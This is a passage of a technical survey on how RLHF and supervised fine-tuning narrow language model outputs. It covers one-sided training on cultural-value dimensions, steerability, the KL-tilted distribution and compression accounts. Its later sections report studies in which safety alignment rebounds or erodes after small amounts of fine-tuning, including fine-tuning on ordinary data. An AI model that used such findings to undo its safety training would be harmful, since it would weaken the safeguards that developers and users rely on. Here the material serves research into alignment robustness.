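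| Sampling noise | The odds drift in different directions in different runs | More samples per step or smaller steps |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The odds move towards the examples before RLHF starts | More varied examples |

Repeating a run with different random seeds would separate the effect of noise from any systematic effect. To a first approximation, noise leaves each answer's expected probability unchanged, so a hundred runs might each become narrow while their pooled answers stayed varied. If every run narrowed towards the same answer, noise couldn't be the main cause. In the test with 1s and 2s, most of the runs that collapsed did so to the same number, which suggests a systematic effect with some noise added.

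Noise is a poor explanation for why different models give similar answers, because independent errors should make their answers differ. Shared training data, text copied from other models and common tastes among raters are more likely causes. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared or synthetic data, but say the exact causes remain unclear because developers keep their training details private.

Familiar answers could become more common because the reward model scores familiar text higher, or because answers that are already frequent gain probability faster during training. Comparing the trained model with best-of-n sampling, as suggested earlier for other traits, can separate these explanations. If familiar answers also become more common under best-of-n, even though they are no better than the others, the reward model must have scored them higher.

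The Olmo 3 results suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes the largest loss of variety, and this is the best-supported explanation at least in that model family. They provide much weaker evidence about the other causes, because no Olmo 3 stage trained a policy against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. A direct experiment would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on either narrow or varied examples, then run RLHF on each copy with the same human comparisons, using several values of β and several seeds. Measuring the odds between equally good answers before and after each stage would show how much each cause contributes.

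## Whether other answers are lost or only made less likely

At any finite reward and positive β, the tilted distribution can lower an answer's probability but never reduce it to zero. But with a small β, an answer can become so rare that nobody would ever see it by repeating the question. Whether a different prompt can bring the answer back matters more than whether its probability is exactly zero.

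Suppose RLHF trains a model to suggest coffee. If it suggests water when someone mentions avoiding caffeine, only its default has changed. It might still suggest coffee, even though it can tell that water has no caffeine. Or it might no longer be able to tell which drink fits the request. Below, an answer is "suppressed" if a suitable prompt, or a little training that doesn't teach that answer, brings it back. It is "lost" if the model would have to learn it again.

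### Training models towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of disagreements about cultural values. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 two-option questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing cultures.

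| Dimension | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal say, open to questioning leaders | Deference to hierarchy |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Structure and predictability |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and status |
| Time orientation | Tradition and nearer-term results | Thrift and future benefits |
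| Indulgence | Restraint | Freedom to enjoy life |

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per set-up. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They held out for testing every question about work or family and a third of the others.

Three multiple-choice tests measured the effects. The first used a neutral prompt to measure the default, or how often the model favoured the trained side. The second measured steerability, using a prompt that stated a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and instructed the model to follow it regardless of what it would otherwise recommend. The third measured recognition, and the model only had to identify which option matched the principle. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the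 model chose correctly for both sides, so always picking the same option would score zero and guessing at random would score about 25%.

The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. The default starts at 50% because the runs cover both sides of every dimension.

| | Default on trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
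| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The change carried over to topics absent from training. On both work and family questions, the fine-tuned models favoured the trained side 99% of the time and could be steered on only about 1% of questions.

With DPO, the model's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty weight. Steerability and recognition, however, stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still follow instructions to take the other side.

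Under RLHF, the default on the trained side rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. Steerability and recognition declined during training at every β, and faster when the penalty was weaker. At β = 0.001, reversing the preference on a random quarter of the training questions left the default almost unchanged at 93%, while reversing 45% lowered it to 70%.

The RLHF runs don't fit the tilt very well. The reward model that favoured hierarchy scored that side higher by a median of 0.42, so at β = 0.05 the tilt should multiply its odds by about 4,400. The trained model still favoured equal standing by default. Unless the original odds against hierarchy were greater than about 4,400 to 1, training stopped short of the optimum.

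The set-up also differs from ordinary RLHF. To avoid sampling, Dierking and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the two listed answers to sum to one and applied the KL penalty only to the split between them, so nothing kept the model from moving probability to other text. At β = 0.1, the final models gave the two answer letters only 13% of the next-token probability, down from more than 90% before training. Some of the damage may come from this shortcut. Each configuration also had only one run.

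### Refusal or failure to recognise

When steering failed, the model usually failed the recognition test too. On fewer questions, it recognised the right option but still chose the other when told to follow the principle. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal explains only a small part of the loss of steerability.

However, a model could fail the recognition test even if it could tell which option matched the principle, because it had learned to pick the trained side in every question of this form. The fine-tuned models scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they were mostly choosing the same option whatever the principle.

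Their free-text answers suggest that training suppressed the other side without completely removing it. An AI judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and 7 meant fully taking the requested side. Late in supervised training, the Llama models were steerable on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. Yet when told to argue for the side opposed by training, they averaged 4.89. This was down from 6.28 originally, but it means their answers still leaned towards the requested side on average.

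In free text, the models with the weaker penalty were easier to steer. Under RLHF, average steerability ended at 5.38 for β = 0.001 and 4.31 for β = 0.1. Steerability declined with the length of training instead. A weaker penalty therefore reduced steerability only in the multiple-choice tests.

To see whether the abilities could return, the researchers further trained the fine-tuned Llama models on recognition questions alone. As the table shows, steerability came back while most of the trained default remained. The recovery extended to free text and to the held-out topics. It was less consistent in individual runs, and in one the default on the trained side dropped to 35%.

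Recognition training also teaches the task, and both scores ended above those of the original model, so this is weaker evidence for suppression than it appears. The researchers repeated the experiment with political survey questions from the Pew Research Center, on which the original model recognised only 13% of the answers and was steerable on 46%. One-sided training raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability to 31%, so the two don't always decline together. Recognition training then raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%, both above the original model's scores, so at least some of the gain must be new learning.

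A cleaner test would train a model towards one side of power distance, then train it further on recognition questions about only a different dimension, such as indulgence. If the model could then be steered on power distance again, the extra training couldn't have taught it the missing perspective.

### Why the formula for one prompt doesn't cover another

The tilted distribution is derived separately for each prompt. A neutral question and the same question with an added instruction are different prompts, with different reference probabilities and rewards. If training includes only the neutral question, nothing in the theory implies that the model's answer to the version with the instruction will change.

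A network uses the same weights for both. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a standard approximation for how learning spreads between prompts. After one small training step on prompt x, the change in the model's token scores on another prompt x′ is roughly

−η K(x′, x) G(x)

Here η is the step size, and G(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores on x. K(x′, x) measures how much the outputs on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If K were zero for every pair of different prompts, each prompt would be a separate problem.

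Suppose training raises the log odds of coffee over water by 5 on "Suggest a drink", and 80% of this change carries over to "Suggest a drink without caffeine". If the original model was 20 times as likely to suggest water as coffee on the longer prompt, its log odds of water over coffee were about 3. Training lowers them by 4, to about −1, so the model now suggests water only 27% of the time. A more forceful instruction might still outweigh this change, even though the model seems to have lost the ability to follow the request.

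The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it compares the policy with the reference model only on training prompts. Developers could add prompts with instructions to the training set, so that the penalty or the reward also applies to them.

### Setting the share of each perspective

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default from becoming one-sided. The developer chooses a target q, the share of answers that should express each perspective. Training then maximises the usual penalised reward while keeping KL(p ‖ q) below a set limit, where p is the policy's actual mix of perspectives.

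Since a policy's score falls short of the optimum by β KL(π ‖ π*), the best permitted policy is the one closest to the tilted distribution π*. It is

π(y) = π*(y) × p(s)/p*(s)

where s is the perspective that y expresses, and p*(s) is that perspective's share under the tilt. Every answer within a perspective changes by the same factor, so the answers keep the relative odds that RLHF would have given them. If the limit is replaced by a penalty with weight κ, the new shares are

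p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, with a = κ/(β + κ)

In the drinks example, the perspectives could be "hot" and "cold", with targets of 80% and 20%. At β = 1, the tilt gives water a probability of 5%. Setting κ = 1 raises this to 11%, and an infinite κ raises it to 20%. Coffee stays twice as likely as tea in all three cases. Splitting coffee into two wordings would increase the share of hot drinks under preference matching, but not here, because the target applies to perspectives.

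As β approaches zero, the ordinary tilt would eliminate water, but with the penalty and κ = 1, water would keep about 11% of the probability. It would keep only about 0.2% if hot drinks scored 5 higher.

In the practical version, stance-distribution matching, one AI judge picks out the prompts that involve the chosen dimension, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale between the dimension's two sides. Each answer then gets a bonus of log q(s) − log p̂(s), where p̂(s) is the recent share of answers at that point on the scale, so stances that are too rare get a larger bonus. The method pools answers to different prompts, which the formulas above don't cover. A model could therefore match the target while always answering each question from one side, as long as that side varied between questions.

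In two trial runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward favoured one side of one dimension while the target applied to another dimension.

| Rewarded side | Default on rewarded side | Dimension with a target | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and status | 43% → 97% | Power distance | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Freedom to enjoy life | 82% → 91% | Individualism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

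The mix moved towards the target in both runs but didn't reach it. In the run on individualism, many questions also involved indulgence, so the reward and the target partly conflicted. The same judge supplied the training signal and measured the result, so the result may overstate how well the method works. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

### The compression account

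Another theory, from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, is that behaviour learned in pretraining might survive alignment because pretraining uses vastly more data than alignment does.

They measure how well a model fits a data set by how much the model could compress the data. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The compression rate is the length of the encoded data divided by its original length. Minimising this rate is equivalent to minimising the ordinary training loss.

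Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model trained on a large pretraining data set, then a small alignment set, then an even smaller fine-tuning set. As the fine-tuning data grow, the model's fit to the alignment data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to k, the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million of alignment, k is 10,000. They compare the effect to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

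The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the model learned from all three data sets at once, in proportion to their sizes, so the order of training has no effect. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, and even a small amount can change a model a great deal. The proof also assumes that there are only two kinds of token, that the data sets are independent, and that the probabilities of texts in each set follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. The paper names the choice of distribution as its main theoretical limitation.

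A more serious problem is that the paper interprets a better fit as damage. Its theorem states that a "normalised" rate rises for both older data sets, but this rate is a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise means a better fit. Direct calculation from the same assumptions suggests that the new data slightly worsen the fit to the large set and improve the fit to the small one about k times as fast, because independent new data dilute the large set, which had dominated the model's predictions. Fine-tuning that reverses alignment contradicts the alignment data, so it isn't independent of them. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the smaller set is more sensitive, but not the claim that further training makes the model forget it.

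The experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models towards one kind of answer, such as positive film reviews or safe replies, then fine-tuned them on fewer examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the initial training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower, with the decline slowing over time. This "rebound" was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. The old behaviour returned after so few examples that the models were probably not learning it from scratch, which suggests that the initial training had suppressed it rather than erased it.

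A separate experiment took earlier and later versions of a model from a single fine-tuning run and trained each on the other's answers. Training the later version on the earlier version's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. This is weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the two losses were measured on different texts, and the earlier version's answers may have been easier to predict.

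### Later tests of the rebound

Huang and colleagues reproduced the rebound in 2026 with supervised fine-tuning of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They found it in both directions, as models trained to give bad advice also returned quickly to normal after training on good advice. Ji and colleagues had found that more initial training made the reversal faster, but Huang and colleagues found that it was fast however long the initial training had lasted.

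They also fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Safety still declined, and it did so faster in models that had learned a single stock refusal than in those that had learned varied ones. The rebound therefore doesn't require examples of the opposite behaviour.

Their explanation doesn't involve the amount of pretraining data. In the simplest case, with one-token answers and no spread of learning between tokens, the share S of aligned answers changes in proportion to

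S(1 − S) × [(u − v)·p − S Σu² + (1 − S) Σv²]

Here u is the distribution among aligned answers, v is the distribution among the others, and p is the distribution of the new training data. Only the first term in the brackets depends on the new data. The second term lowers S, and its effect is stronger when the aligned answers are less varied. For example, Σu² is 1 for a single stock refusal and 0.1 for ten equally common ones. The formula doesn't include the pretrained model, so alignment can be fragile even without a pull towards pretraining.

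Huang and colleagues reversed the safety training of Gemma-2-2B until its safety score was back at its starting level, then measured the probability it gave to the safe answers from the first training stage. In one run, these answers remained more likely than in the original model. Their average log probability per token was −1.38 in the original model, −1.15 after 128 steps of safety training had been reversed, and −1.04 after 1,024 steps had been reversed. Models with longer initial training also relearned the safe behaviour faster. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can suppress answers without erasing them, because models with the same visible behaviour still differed according to their history. The experiment used supervised training with very small steps, so the result may not carry over to RLHF.

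Other researchers have adopted the compression account without testing it directly. For example, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends it from whole data sets to single training examples.

### How much is really lost

Results from fine-tuning for practical purposes are more mixed. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal or medical material and separately tested what each could do when prompted well, what it did by default, and how reliably it followed instructions. Default behaviour and robustness changed the most, and supervised fine-tuning degraded the models far more than DPO did.

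In the legal experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered the Llama models' instruction-following score by 13.5%, but after DPO was added the score was only 1.7% below the original. This suggests the ability had been suppressed rather than lost, although the DPO data may have taught some of it again. Performance in other languages fell by as much as 29% under supervised fine-tuning. That looks more like a loss of ability, but we can't tell from the score alone whether a better prompt or a little training would restore it.

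In most of these results, therefore, the other answers seem to have been suppressed rather than lost. The same seems true of the variety that users can recover by asking for several answers at once. The best evidence for some real loss is the decline in free-text steerability, because a habit of picking one of two listed options can't explain it.

Whether an answer counts as lost or only less likely also depends on how someone tries to recover it. As the film-quotation experiments illustrated, reinforcement learning can't restore an answer that the model never produces, whereas supervised training can supply it directly. A suppressed answer may therefore be easy to restore with a few supervised examples even when further RLHF can't restore it.
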